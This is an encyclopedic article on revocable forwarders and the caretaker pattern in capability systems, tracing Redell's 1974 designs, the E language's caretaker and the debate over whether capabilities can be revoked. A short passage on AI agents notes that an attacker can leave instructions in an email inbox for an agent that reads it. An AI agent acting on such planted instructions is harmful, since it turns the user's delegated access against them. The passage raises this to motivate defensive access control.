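# Revocable forwarders and the caretaker pattern in capability systems

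## Capabilities and why they are hard to take back

A revocable forwarder is a piece of software that passes a user's requests to a resource until someone switches it off. Programmers use it mainly in capability systems, a family of operating systems and programming languages in which whoever holds a reference to an object may use that object. Such a reference is called a *capability*. It names one particular object, and no program can create a capability for something it has no access to. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Capabilities prevent a whole class of security failures, but access granted through them is difficult to withdraw. The forwarder is the usual remedy, and the caretaker pattern is its best-known form.

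### An open file as a capability

*What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) uses the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word to show the difference a capability makes. When a person picks a file from the "Open" dialog on today's systems, the operating system gives Word the file's path as a string of characters. Word then sends the path back with a request to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the person may open it. Nothing ties the request to the person's choice, so Word could send the path of any other file the person owns and the check would succeed.

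Now suppose Word starts with access to nothing. The person picks a file in a dialog box that looks the same as before, and the operating system opens the file and gives Word a handle to it. That handle is a capability. Word can use it to read and change that document, but cannot reach the person's other files or the network because it has no handles to those.

Unix has offered both arrangements for decades. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program needs the power to open any file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) opens both files first and passes `cat` two *file descriptors*, the small numbers by which a Unix process refers to its open files. Those two descriptors are all the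 access `cat` needs for the job, although Unix still runs it with the user's full powers. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes file descriptors as nearly, but not quite, equivalent to the capabilities of a pure capability system.

The more familiar arrangement is an *access control list*, in which the system records who may do what with each resource. The owner can withdraw a user's access by removing their name from the list.

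Even changing a file's permissions may not revoke access immediately. In 2009 a user complained to the Linux kernel mailing list that a program could keep reading an open file after someone had changed its permissions. David Wagner (2009), a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that Unix was working as designed: it checks permissions when a program opens a file, not at each read or write. Permissions therefore control who can get a descriptor, but not the use of descriptors already issued. The Linux manual page *chmod(2)* records an exception. On NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, tightening permissions affects open files at once, because the server that stores the file checks each request and can refuse the next one.

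The standard argument for preferring handles to lists is a true story from the programmer Norm Hardy, which Habitat Chronicles retells. A company that rented out time on shared computers offered its customers a compiler, which had permission to write billing records to an accounting file. A customer told the compiler to put its output in a file and gave the name of the accounting file. The system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, which it was, so the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem, because the compiler had permissions from both the operators and the customer and no way to indicate which it was using. In a capability system, the operators would have given the compiler a capability for the accounting file, and the customer would have given it another for the output. The customer could not have sent the output to the accounting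 file without having a capability for that file.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

The literature on capabilities usually explains ideas with three characters, Alice, Bob and Carol, who stand for objects, which are pieces of running software with their own code and memory. Alice, the *grantor*, wants to give Bob, the *recipient*, access to Carol, the *target*. In an object-capability system, objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold. The *reference graph* is a map of which objects can reach which others at a given moment, with each object drawn as a dot and each reference as an arrow from its holder to the object it names.

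Alice begins with a reference to Bob and a reference to Carol. Bob has no reference to Carol. Alice then sends Bob this message:

`bob.foo(carol)`

Here `foo` stands for any operation. Miller and colleagues suggest imagining Bob as a printer and the operation as `print`, so that Alice is asking Bob to print information from Carol. Her message both makes the request and gives Bob a reference to Carol. Once it arrives, the graph has a new arrow from Bob to Carol. Alice keeps her own arrow because Bob received a copy of her reference, which works as well as the original.

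If Bob's code stores the reference, it remains usable after the print job ends, because it has no expiry date. Bob can also delegate by copying, which means sending the reference to any other object he can reach, say Ted, with a message of the same form, `ted.foo(carol)`. Alice plays no part in this second step and may have no reference to Ted.

The rules do put some limit on the spread. Alice could make the introduction only because she held references to both Bob and Carol, and Bob can pass Carol to Ted only by way of a reference to Ted. Miller and Shapiro compress this into the phrase "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two parts of the graph with no path between them can never become connected, so Alice can work out beforehand which objects could conceivably end up with a reference to Carol. Knowing that is useful before she sends the message and of little help afterwards. Once a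 party holds a capability, Miller and colleagues write, nobody else can remove it, and that includes the creator of the resource. (They deny that this makes access irrevocable.)

### The problem as Redell put it

The classic statement of the difficulty is David Redell's doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974). Redell had in mind a "computer utility", a large shared machine that would serve the general public much as an electricity company does. People would rent programs and data to one another, and sometimes sublet them, without much mutual trust. Trust would also change over time, for example when an employee left a company or a renter was late with a payment.

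Redell analyzes protection in terms of the *domain*, the set of privileges with which a process is running at a given time. In the typical system the thesis describes, a capability consists of a unique identifier for the object, the object's type, and a set of privileges such as reading or writing. A domain can freely copy its capabilities and hand them out, but it cannot tamper with them to gain more access. Redell writes of domains trusting and suspecting each other, and explains in a footnote that this is shorthand for their owners' feelings.

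Domain A has a capability for an object X and gives domain B a copy. This works well for as long as A's trust in B stays where it was. Then A comes to trust B less. The obvious response is to issue B a new, weaker capability in place of the old one. Say the old one allowed reading and writing and the new one allows only reading. Nothing compels B to throw the old one away, so A has to assume that B holds both, and what B can do to X is the union of the two sets:

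{read, write} ∪ {read} = {read, write}

B's privileges are the union of those granted by each capability B holds, so A can add to them by issuing more capabilities but can never reduce them that way. As Redell put it, "privileges once granted can never be revoked." Even an honest B would find it a nuisance to exchange the old capability for a new one, because B may have made several copies of the old one and passed some of them on.

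A could instead try to track down the copies. Redell considered the case in which A controls B and can search all of B's memory, weakening each copy it finds. If B is running, A has to stop it first, because the copies are "moving targets". Some copies may already be in domains outside A's control. To prevent this, A would have to restrict B's communication with everyone else, which is hard to do and would severely limit what B can do.

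Another proposal of the time was to give each capability a flag that, when set, forbids copying. A could then place a single uncopyable capability in B's memory and weaken it later, sure that no others existed. But programs pass arguments by copying them, so a capability with the flag set could not be used as an argument in a call. Redell judged such capabilities "virtually useless".

Only the operating system has access to everybody's memory. To weaken every outstanding capability for the object X, it would have to suspend all other activity and search every domain on the machine. Redell found a shortcut for one case, where the owner wants to take all privileges away from all holders. The owner can copy X and destroy the original, or the system can give X a new identifier so that the old capabilities no longer match anything. Both methods also cut off any recipients the owner still trusts.

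A more selective search has its own problem. Suppose domain D received one capability for X from B and another from C. If A withdraws what B was given, D should lose the first capability but keep the second. A can't specify this by listing domains to search, and to do better A would need to know far too much about how other people's programs work internally. This seems the most lasting of Redell's objections. Better hardware makes a search faster, but if the two capabilities are identical, searching can't reveal which one came through B.

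### Severing access, destroying the object, reclaiming the storage

People use "revocation" to mean cutting off one holder's access, destroying the object itself, or reclaiming the storage it occupies. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on the capability operating system EROS, had to distinguish these meanings in a mailing-list discussion in October 2005.

Shapiro (2005) wrote in *Revocation vs destruction* that destruction is for when "you want the object gone. Permanently." Selective revocation is for when one person should lose access and another should keep it. In EROS, a service called a space bank supplies the storage for objects, and the banks form a hierarchy. Anyone who can destroy the bank that supplied an object's storage, or a bank above it, can destroy the object. So can anyone who holds a capability that permits the object's own "destroy" operation, if it has one.

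Revoking access through a forwarder is like removing one colleague from a shared document, which leaves the document unchanged for everyone else. Carol still exists, and Alice can still use her. Deleting the document would instead end access for everyone, including the owner. Closing the account that pays for the storage would free the space, but it would also delete the document and everything else in the account. A revocable forwarder does neither of these.

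Destruction also requires the right capability or control of the storage, while by Shapiro's account anyone who inserts a wrapper can selectively revoke access. A wrapper, in EROS, is an object that stands in front of another and passes messages on to it. As a result, a recipient such as Bob may have good reason to rely on Carol's code and still be unable to rely on keeping access to Carol. For that reason, Shapiro thought that recipients should be able to detect wrappers.

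If EROS is a guide, the need to cut off a single holder arises less often than Redell's examples suggest. In *Wrapper design patterns* (2005), Shapiro went through the uses of wrappers in practice and called selective revocation "a VERY rare operation". The space bank used it so that one bank could be removed without bringing down the rest. Shapiro could name only one other use, a monitor that policed messages between security levels in a related system, and admitted to having trouble believing that the list was so short. However, this is one designer's recollection of the inner workings of an operating system, and Redell's late-paying renter is a different sort of case, because the trust changes in response to something that happens outside the machine.

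### Agents, tool calls and hops

Trust can also change quickly in systems that use AI agents. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and issues requests to other software, sometimes through other agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, emphasises that such systems make decisions and act with limited human supervision. A *tool call* is one of these requests, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as anything that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or send information. A *hop* is one step in a chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which authority passes through three hops: from the user to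 an orchestrator (the agent that plans the work), from the orchestrator to a sub-agent, and from the sub-agent to a tool.

In this setting, Alice is the user, Bob is the orchestrator, Carol is the tool, and Ted is a sub-agent that the user may not know exists. Trust can fall in the middle of a task. For example, Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent has permission to read an email inbox, where an attacker can leave instructions for it. Access that was reasonable when the user started the task may be unwise one message later, and by then the orchestrator may have passed it on. *Bounded Agents* says that the usual token schemes decide whether a program may act for a user when they issue the token. Unix similarly checks a file's permissions when a program opens it and doesn't check them again when the program uses the descriptor.

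Redell, like most designers since, used indirection to make access revocable. Alice keeps the capability for Carol to herself and gives Bob a reference to an intermediate object, which forwards his requests to Carol until Alice makes it stop.

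## Redell's 1974 designs for revocable access

Redell worked out his designs on a hypothetical machine called TCS, for "Typical Capability System", which combined features of real systems such as Multics and HYDRA. Its memory is divided into *segments*, which vary in length and can hold both ordinary data and capabilities. Programs with different privileges call each other through a *domain call*, which works like a procedure call but also changes the privileges on entry and restores them on return.

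Redell considered four ways of revoking access on TCS: putting a caretaker program in front of the object, controlling the recipient, owning the object, and indirection. He found indirection the best, and then designed a second system, NCS, to provide it from the lowest layer of the operating system.

### A caretaker in front of the object

Redell described the caretaker as a standard "escape hatch" in protection systems. To let domain B use an object X, domain A creates a third domain, C, and gives its capability for X to C. B receives only the right to call C, which operates on X for B. If A later trusts B less, A replaces C's capability with a weaker one.

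This works, but every access to X now requires a domain call. If X is a segment, B could otherwise fetch or store a word directly, and Redell expected the call to take much longer than the access.

The caretaker also changes the type of capability that B holds. B would normally have a capability of type "segment" and would write to the segment with the machine's store operation. With a caretaker, B has a capability of type "domain" and must call it instead. B's programmer therefore needs to know whether A has installed a caretaker. The difference would disappear only if the system let domains "masquerade" as other kinds of object.

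Redell's more general complaint was that a caretaker is only a framework for a solution, because something still has to determine which requests C allows. With a single recipient, C can simply use its capability whenever B asks. If A wants several recipients to have different privileges, C has to tell its callers apart and keep track of what each may do, which duplicates the job of the operating system's protection machinery. A can avoid this duplication by creating a separate caretaker for each recipient. These caretakers make no decisions, so Redell thought they might not need a real domain call.

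### Control and ownership

A can search B's memory for copies only if A controls B, which requires B to trust A completely. That trust may be reasonable between a program and one of its own parts, but it is not reasonable between two businesses that rent software to each other.

Ownership requires no such trust. Redell treated it as another privilege that a capability can contain, and whoever holds that privilege may revoke anyone's access to the object. Ownership does not help with the domain that received the same access from two sources.

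Ownership also doesn't help users who pass on capabilities they were given. Suppose A gives capabilities for X to B and C, and B passes a copy to D. B now stands in the same relation to D as A does to B, so B ought to be able to cut D off. A could allow this by giving B the ownership privilege, but then B could also cut off C. Redell found ownership insufficient for anything more selective than withdrawing everybody's access at once.

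### From a pointer to a link segment

With indirection, A keeps the capability and gives B a pointer to it. If the pointer were the address where A stores the capability, B would also need permission to use the capabilities in A's memory, and could then try other addresses too. A safer pointer would cover a single location, or *slot*. B could use whatever capability was in the slot but could not take it out, and A could revoke access by erasing it.

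A slot of this kind is safe only if A never reuses it. B still has the pointer after the erasure, so if A later put a capability for a payroll file there, B could use the file. Redell considered adding identifiers to slots to catch such mistakes, but this meant reinventing the identifiers that the system already gave to objects. It was simpler to create a tiny new segment, which he called a *link segment*, for each slot and let the system's storage allocation keep the segments distinct. A link segment acts as a caretaker that makes no decisions, and using it doesn't require a domain call.

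### Four faults and the "indirect" type

Redell first tried link segments on TCS without changing anything else. A puts the capability for X in location 0 of a new link segment and gives B a capability for that segment. If B stores this capability at location 3 of its own memory and wants word 5 of X, it has to use the three-part address 3|0|5. The 3 selects B's capability for the link segment, the 0 selects the capability for X in that segment, and the 5 selects the word in X.

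Four things go wrong:

- B has to know how many links lie between it and X, because the address needs a zero for each.
- The system can't distinguish a link from an ordinary segment that happens to have a capability in location 0.
- B can stop early. The address 3|0 leads to the capability for X itself, and once B has copied that, A can no longer revoke anything.
- In a chain of several links, only the last one contains privileges for X. The earlier ones contain privileges for the next link, so an intermediary can break the chain but cannot, for example, withdraw writing and leave reading.

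A small change to the operating system fixes all four. A new operation creates an "indirect" capability from a "segment" capability, with every privilege enabled. A gives B the indirect capability and keeps the segment capability, which lets A change the link's contents.

Whenever B uses an indirect capability to access an object, the system fetches the capability stored in the link and removes any privileges that the indirect capability lacks. If the result is also indirect, the system repeats these steps until it reaches a capability that isn't. B can now write 3|5 however many links there are. The system uses the capability for X on B's behalf and never puts it where B could copy it. If B copies the indirect capability or reduces its privileges, the system doesn't follow the link, so B can share the indirect capability without obtaining the one stored in the link.

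Granting revocable access then takes five steps:

1. A creates a link segment.
2. A converts a capability for that segment into an indirect capability.
3. A copies its own capability for X into the link.
4. A reduces the privileges of the copy in the link to those that B should have.
5. A gives B a copy of the indirect capability.

To reduce B's access later, A repeats step 4 with a smaller set of privileges. To end it, A destroys the link.

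Suppose X is a log file that permits reading, overwriting old entries, and appending new ones. A creates a link for B and leaves the privileges {read, write} in it. To share the log with D, B creates a second link, stores its own indirect capability there, and reduces the privileges to {read, append}. D receives an indirect capability for the second link.

When D tries to use the log, the system goes to B's link and finds an indirect capability with {read, append}. It follows that to A's link, where it finds the capability for X with {read, write}. D gets only the privileges that appear at every stage:

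{read, append} ∩ {read, write} = {read}

B included appending in the grant but had no right to append, so D doesn't get it. D can't write either, because B left that out. Along a chain of links, each party can only take privileges away, whereas the privileges of two ordinary capabilities for the same object add up when one domain holds both. If A now removes reading from the first link, both B and D lose it, but if B removes it from the second, only D loses it.

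### Why the links belonged in the base system

Link segments need very little from the operating system, but Redell still regarded them as a simulation of the mechanism he wanted. Granting access ought to be a single operation, but with link segments it takes five steps, which people can get wrong. In step 3, for instance, A might store the indirect capability from step 2 instead of the capability for X. The link then points to itself, and the first attempt to use it puts the operating system in an endless loop. A library procedure would make the five steps more convenient but would not stop anyone from doing them differently. The system could stop following links after a certain number, but Redell thought this "rather ad hoc and inelegant".

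The design is also inefficient. Each revocable grant needs its own segment to hold a single capability. The disks and paged memories of the time handled data in blocks, so large numbers of tiny segments would take up a lot of space and time. The system also has to follow the whole chain on each access. Special hardware could cache where recently used chains led, but links are ordinary segments that any store instruction might overwrite, so the hardware would have to treat every store as a possible change to the cached results.

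From these difficulties Redell drew up seven goals for a new system:

1. Revocation should take effect immediately.
2. It should be possible to revoke each privilege in a capability independently.
3. It should be possible to revoke some of the capabilities for an object and leave others alone, without knowing where all the copies have gone.
4. Anyone who distributes a capability should be able to revoke it, and not just the object's owner.
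5. People using capabilities should not need to know which ones are revocable.
6. Revocability should not cost too much.
7. Revocation should work correctly with type extension, which is the means by which programmers define new kinds of object.

The caretaker domain does not meet the fifth goal because it changes the type of B's capability. Link segments do meet it, and most of their problems involve the sixth goal.

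The last goal is for revocation to apply even to a capability sealed inside another one. For example, a programmer might build a directory out of a segment, and the system might represent the directory by sealing the segment's capability inside a new one of type "directory". If revoking access to the segment didn't affect the sealed capability, anyone could protect a capability from revocation by wrapping it in a new type.

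### Revoker capabilities or a family tree

There were two ways to turn the link segment into a basic operation, and Redell examined both. In the first, the system provides a special *revoker capability*. If *b* is the capability that A intends to give to B, A first obtains a revoker for it:

`r ← revoker(b)`

A keeps *r* and gives B a copy of *b*. Later A can issue the command

`revoke(r, P)`

where P is the set of privileges to keep. The command changes *b* and every copy made from it, but not the capability from which A copied *b* in the first place. Since *r* is itself a capability, A can give it to somebody else, such as a bill collector, and can arrange to revoke that too. A project at Stanford Research Institute was exploring this approach.

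Redell preferred to make some capabilities depend on others rather than use a separate revoker. A can reduce a capability's privileges and then pass a copy to B, or pass the copy first and reduce the privileges later. Redell wanted both orders to leave B with the same privileges, so weakening a capability must also weaken every copy that descends from it.

Redell tried three rules for deciding which capabilities depend on which others. The simplest makes all capabilities for an object depend on one another, but then any recipient can revoke everyone else's access, including A's.

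A better design arranges capabilities in a *family tree*, with the object's first capability as the root and each copy as a child of the capability it came from. Revoking a capability affects everything below it in the tree and nothing else, so A can cut off B without affecting C, and neither B nor C can interfere with A. However, A can no longer move a capability by copying it to a new place and discarding the original, because the copy is only a child and cannot be used to revoke the original's other children.

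Redell solved this by providing two kinds of copying. The ordinary copy operation produces a capability at the same point in the tree, with the same power to revoke. An operation called `son` produces a dependent capability one level down. He called the result a *reduced family tree*. Capabilities at the same point always have the same privileges, because a change to one changes them all.

This did away with the special revoker capabilities, would probably take fewer resources to implement, and let Redell use one mechanism for both revocation and type extension. But A could no longer delegate the power to revoke and later take that power back. Redell admitted that the choice was not clear-cut, and that someone who considered this ability important might decide the other way.

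### Deciding in advance

Redell also conceded "one valid complaint" about the reduced family tree, that it "forces an early decision" about which capabilities the grantor may eventually want to revoke. If A gives B an ordinary copy, B is A's equal in the tree, and A can't revoke B's access without losing its own. A also can't make the copy dependent later.

Redell advised granting revocable access whenever there was any doubt about the recipient. He argued that partial trust often rests on incomplete knowledge and is therefore likely to change. A grantor with enough reservations to restrict a capability's privileges should also make it revocable.

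The argument applies to recipients whom the grantor already partly distrusts, but it is less helpful for an employee whom everyone trusted until the day they left the company. The safe habit is to make nearly every grant revocable, and whether that is practical depends on the sixth goal. Later forwarders have the same limitation. If Alice has already given Bob a direct reference to Carol, putting a forwarder in front of Carol does not affect that reference.

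### How the new system would work

In NCS, a capability is information sealed in a box, and a box can contain another box. To make a revocable grant, A seals its capability in what Redell called a *revoker* box. This gives the sealed capability its own identity but leaves the type, object and privileges visible. It also creates a new child in the family tree. A keeps one copy of the sealed capability and gives B another.

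Anyone with a copy can use it to revoke all the other copies, which is awkward if there are many recipients. In Redell's example, a professor lets a class use a grading program, and any student could revoke the whole class's access. To prevent this, the professor adds a *locker* box to each student's copy, which stops the student from changing what is inside. The professor's own copy has no locker and can still be used to revoke everyone's access in one step.

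The boxes are a way of describing the behavior. In the machine, a word of memory contains only the capability's identifier and one bit for the locker. The system keeps the privileges in a central table, the *map*, with one entry for each revoker box. All copies of a capability lead to the same entry, so the system can revoke them together by changing that entry, without searching for them. The design still uses indirection, but the links are in a table that only the operating system can write to. A new entry always refers to a capability that already exists, so users cannot create loops.

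The system still has to follow chains of entries. To use a capability that has been passed on several times, it visits each entry in turn and intersects the privileges. Redell acknowledged that the overhead was "relatively high" and relied on a small, fast associative memory to hold the results for recently used capabilities. An item holding the result of a whole chain was 50 percent larger than one holding a single map entry, but its size didn't depend on the chain's length.

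Revoking a capability makes some stored results out of date. Finding exactly those results would have required complicated back-references, so Redell had the system discard all the stored results for the same object. The system would then have to recompute results for some capabilities unaffected by the revocation.

The map could also fill up. Redell estimated that a malicious program sealing a capability every millisecond would fill a table of a million words in a few minutes. He proposed limiting each account's space in the map and using a background process to clear dead entries.

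NCS was a design on paper. Redell could point to good results with similar fast memory in Multics, but he had no measurements of revocable capabilities in use. His claim to have met the sixth goal depends on guesses about how long chains would be and how often people would revoke access.

Redell left out an "unrevoke" operation, although the map would have made it fairly easy to add. Revoking a privilege only masks it, so the system could have restored it later. A grantor could then have suspended access temporarily without distributing new capabilities afterwards. But the system could no longer have deleted an entry automatically once all its privileges were gone, and restored privileges would not have fit neatly into the family tree.

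### Access that ends with the call

When Alice asks Bob to print something from Carol, Bob needs access to Carol only until the job is done. Redell proposed *revocable parameters* for such cases. A program making a domain call passes a list of true-or-false values, one for each parameter, marking which capabilities the system should revoke when the call returns.

The system seals each marked capability in a revoker box. It gives one copy to the called program and puts the other on the call stack. When the call returns, the system takes the stored copies off the stack and revokes all their privileges. Any copies that the called program kept or passed to others also stop working, and the caller doesn't have to revoke them itself.

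The caller can leave a parameter unmarked if it trusts the program it is calling. Redell expected this to be the usual case, because experience suggested that most domain calls were requests to the system itself. Leaving parameters unmarked in those calls would avoid a good deal of extra work. The grantor still has to decide in advance, but it does so by setting one value in a call it was already making.

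### What the later names refer to

Later writers credit Redell with the revocable forwarder and the caretaker pattern, although neither is the design he recommended. Miller and colleagues describe a two-part forwarder. Bob has the front part, which passes his messages through the rear part to Carol. Alice has the rear part and can make it drop its reference to Carol. Miller and colleagues write that Redell described "exactly this method" in 1974.

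The closest match in the thesis is the link segment. B's indirect capability corresponds to the front part of the forwarder, and the link that A can still change corresponds to the rear. The two designs don't match exactly, though. In Redell's design the operating system follows the link, whereas the forwarder consists of running objects that relay messages. A link also lets A revoke write access but leave read access, while the forwarder that Miller and colleagues describe is either on or off.

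The caretaker in the programming language E, which Miller and Shapiro call "a slight simplification" of Redell's pattern, combines several of his ideas. Like the caretaker domain, from which it takes its name and method, it is a separate piece of code that receives each request and repeats it to the target. The variable that holds its reference to the target serves as a link segment. The grantor's separate revoker, which clears that variable, resembles the revoker capability that Redell considered and rejected. The E version has no equivalent of his family tree.

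The caretaker domain probably did better in programming languages than Redell expected because his two main objections depend on the machine he had in mind. On TCS, a caretaker replaced a quick memory access with a slow call and forced B to use a different operation. In an object-capability language, Bob can use Carol only by sending her messages, so a forwarder adds another message of the same kind. If the forwarder can relay any message without knowing in advance what Carol accepts, Bob can use it just as he would use Carol.

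## The caretaker in the E language, and whether it revokes anything

E is a programming language for combining software from people who may not trust one another. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes it as distributed, persistent and secure, and demonstrates it with CapDesk, a virus-safe desktop. A caretaker in E takes only a few lines of code. People have long argued over whether it really revokes anything, because the recipient, Bob, keeps everything that Alice gave him.

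### How the caretaker works

Miller and Shapiro start from the message `bob.foo(carol)`. If Alice wants to grant access only until she changes her mind, she has to give Bob a different object. She gets one from a *caretaker maker*, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```
makeCaretaker(target):

    caretaker:  on any message (verb, arguments),
                    send the same message to target

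    revoker:    on the message revoke(),
                    set target to null

    give back both the caretaker and the revoker
```

Alice uses it as follows:

```
carol2, carol2Revoker = makeCaretaker(carol)
bob.foo(carol2)
```

When Alice calls the maker, E creates a new variable named `target` and stores her reference to Carol in it. E then creates the caretaker and the revoker. Each is a *closure*, a piece of code together with the variables it uses from its surroundings. They share one `target` variable, so any change the revoker makes to it also affects the caretaker. No other object can read or set the variable.

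In the reference graph, arrows go from Bob to the caretaker, from the caretaker to the variable, and from the variable to Carol. Arrows also go from Alice to the revoker and from the revoker to the variable. Miller and Shapiro count the variable as a separate object because the caretaker and the revoker both have access to it.

Suppose Carol keeps a running total, and Bob sends the message `carol2.add(3)`. An E object normally has a method for each message it accepts, but the caretaker has only a *matcher*, a clause that handles any message for which the object has no method. The matcher receives the message's name, "add", and the list of arguments, [3], and sends them on to whatever `target` currently refers to. Carol adds 3 to the total. Since the matcher doesn't depend on what Carol can do, the same caretaker maker also works for a printer or a file. Miller and Shapiro compare this to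 Java's `Proxy` and to a similar feature of Smalltalk.

To end Bob's access, Alice sends `carol2Revoker.revoke()`, which sets `target` to null. Bob can still send `carol2.add(3)`, and the caretaker still receives it, but the message no longer reaches Carol. Alice's own reference to Carol doesn't go through `target`, so it still works. If Bob has passed `carol2` to Ted, Ted loses access too because, as Miller and colleagues explain, Bob had only the forwarder to give. All this assumes that Carol never hands out direct references to herself.

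### Why the revoker is a separate object

Anyone who has a reference to an object can send it any message it accepts, so if `revoke` were a method of the caretaker, Bob could revoke the access of everyone who shared the caretaker, much as a student could in Redell's example of the grading program. The method would also conflict with Carol's own `revoke` operation, if she had one. With `revoke` in a separate object, the caretaker forwards `carol2.revoke()` to Carol like any other message, and only someone with a reference to `carol2Revoker` can switch the caretaker off.

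The revoker is itself a capability, so Alice can give it to somebody else. For example, she might want a supervisor to be able to stop Bob without being able to use Carol. The revoker accepts only one message and provides no way to reach Carol, so it is safe to give to the supervisor. Alice can even put a caretaker in front of the revoker:

```
supervisorRevoker, cancel = makeCaretaker(carol2Revoker)
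```

The supervisor gets `supervisorRevoker` and can use it to cut Bob off. If Alice sends `cancel.revoke()` first, the supervisor loses that power and Bob's access continues. Redell's reduced family tree did not allow this. If Alice throws away the only reference to a revoker, nobody can ever switch off its caretaker.

Each call to the maker creates a new variable. If Alice gives `carol2` to both Bob and Dave, they depend on the same variable, and she can only cut them both off together. To be able to revoke their access independently, she needs two caretakers:

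```
carolForBob, bobRevoker = makeCaretaker(carol)
carolForDave, daveRevoker = makeCaretaker(carol)
```

Both caretakers forward to the same Carol, so Dave still sees any changes Bob makes to her. If Alice gave Bob and Dave the same caretaker and now wants to cut off only Bob, she can revoke it and send Dave a new one. But Dave then has to replace every copy of the old reference, including any he passed to other people.

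### Filters, logs and switches that go both ways

Programmers can restrict access in other ways by changing the matcher. If the matcher checks the name of each message against a list before forwarding it, Alice can let Bob read from Carol but not write to her. Miller and Shapiro call this a *filtering facet* and note that it is possible even in Unix, where Alice could run a process that takes requests from Bob and carries out the acceptable ones using her own permissions. A matcher could also log each message before forwarding it, so that Alice could see how Bob used his access.

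If Alice can change the list of permitted messages later, she can revoke write access and leave read access, as she could with Redell's link segments. The basic E caretaker cannot restore access. To allow that, a programmer can keep the reference to Carol and add a variable called `enabled`, which the matcher checks before forwarding anything. Alice can then set it to false and back to true as often as she likes.

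### The argument that capabilities are irrevocable

In 2001, 27 years after Redell's thesis, Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell compared several formal models of access control. They wrote that in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible." Miller and colleagues call this belief the "Irrevocability Myth" and explain why a reasonable person might hold it. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

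1. Once Bob has a capability, nobody but Bob can remove it.
2. Having a capability is enough to give Bob access to the object it refers to.
3. Therefore, nobody else can end Bob's access to that object.

Miller and colleagues accept both premises. With a caretaker, though, Bob's capability refers to the caretaker, and he never had one for Carol. Alice can't end his access to the caretaker, but the argument doesn't show that she can't end his access to Carol, because he could reach Carol only while the caretaker forwarded his messages.

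Chander and colleagues' way of modeling access makes this easy to miss. Kissel, in *Access Controls and Trust Management*, a set of lecture slides, presents one of their models, in which each subject *s* has a set of capabilities C(*s*). Each capability is a pair consisting of an object *o* and a right *r*, and the model has a single rule for access:

*s* can use right *r* on object *o* if and only if (*o*, *r*) ∈ C(*s*)

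In this model, granting a right adds a pair to the set and revoking it removes the pair. The model omits what an object does when somebody uses it. Bob's set contains the pair (carol2, call) both before and after Alice uses the revoker, and it never contains (carol, call). According to the rule, Bob never had access to Carol, so there was nothing for Alice to revoke.

Miller and colleagues think the common comparison of capabilities to keys has also contributed to the myth. A person can copy a key and give it away, but the door it opens has no keys to other doors. In an object-capability system, an object that Bob can use may hold capabilities of its own, which makes a forwarder possible. Miller and colleagues argue that Chander and colleagues' model of capabilities as references is a model of keys, and that the comparison leaves out object capabilities, the type found in most working capability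 systems.

The original claim is still partly true despite this reply, since a caretaker has no effect on a direct reference that Bob already holds. Miller and Shapiro don't consider this a defect. They say removing rights he already had would violate *his* security.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's own answer to Chander and colleagues depends on a distinction between two kinds of access. A program's *permissions* determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its *authority* also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through other programs' behavior. They adapted the distinction from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder.

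For example, Alice may have permission to read the Unix file `/etc/passwd` when Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob a copy of the text whenever he asks, Bob has the authority to read the file. This authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send messages to Bob, and her behavior. If she stops sending copies, Bob loses his authority even though nobody's permissions have changed.

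The same distinction applies to the caretaker:

| | Before revocation | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's permission to call the caretaker | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's permission to call Carol | No | No |
| Bob's authority over Carol, through the caretaker | Yes | No |

Chander and colleagues considered only permissions, and none of Bob's permissions change. The reference graph does lose the arrow from the shared variable to Carol, but Bob never held that reference.

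The dispute is about more than the meaning of "revoke", because people control access in order to control what others can do. Suppose Carol is a bank account. Anyone who argues that Alice didn't revoke Bob's access to it, since his permissions stayed the same, would also have to say that he had no access while he was withdrawing money.

What counts as a permission also depends on where one draws the line between the underlying system and the programs that run on it. Bob would lose the use of Carol in both E and Redell's NCS, but the caretaker in E is an ordinary program, so Alice revokes authority rather than a permission. NCS did the same job with a table inside the operating system, so removing a privilege from the table would have revoked a permission.

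### The security officer's list

The distinction matters in practice when someone investigates a security incident. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wrote that a security officer would need to find out who had access to a compromised object. They proposed that the system list everyone with permission to use it.

Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would leave out anyone who used a caretaker. Suppose Carol is a customer database and someone has tampered with the records. Bob could have done it through `carol2`, but he isn't on the list because he has no permission to use Carol directly. Alice has unintentionally hidden him from the officer by following the good practice of giving him no more access than he needed. Miller and Shapiro observe that the list can mislead the officer even if nobody is malicious or makes a mistake.

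The officer also can't use the list to check whether a revocation has worked, because Bob isn't on it before or after Alice uses the revoker.

A list of everyone with authority over Carol would be more useful, but it's much harder to produce. The officer could start by following every path in the reference graph that leads to her. This would find Bob, along with many people who are connected to Carol only through objects that would never forward a request. According to Miller and Shapiro, this kind of analysis gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To resolve a "maybe", the officer has to study the code of the objects along each path.

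Karger and Herbert's request was therefore reasonable, and caretakers make it harder to meet. Karger's *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988) devotes a chapter to the problem of tracing access. Caretakers that keep logs would help, but only if the officer knew where to find them all.

### Trusting the caretaker's code

Bob's authority over Carol ends only if the caretaker works as intended. A badly written caretaker could respond to his first message by giving him a direct reference to Carol, and the revoker would then be useless. Alice can't rule this out from the reference graph alone, because the caretaker has access to Carol and receives Bob's messages, so she also has to know what the caretaker's code does.

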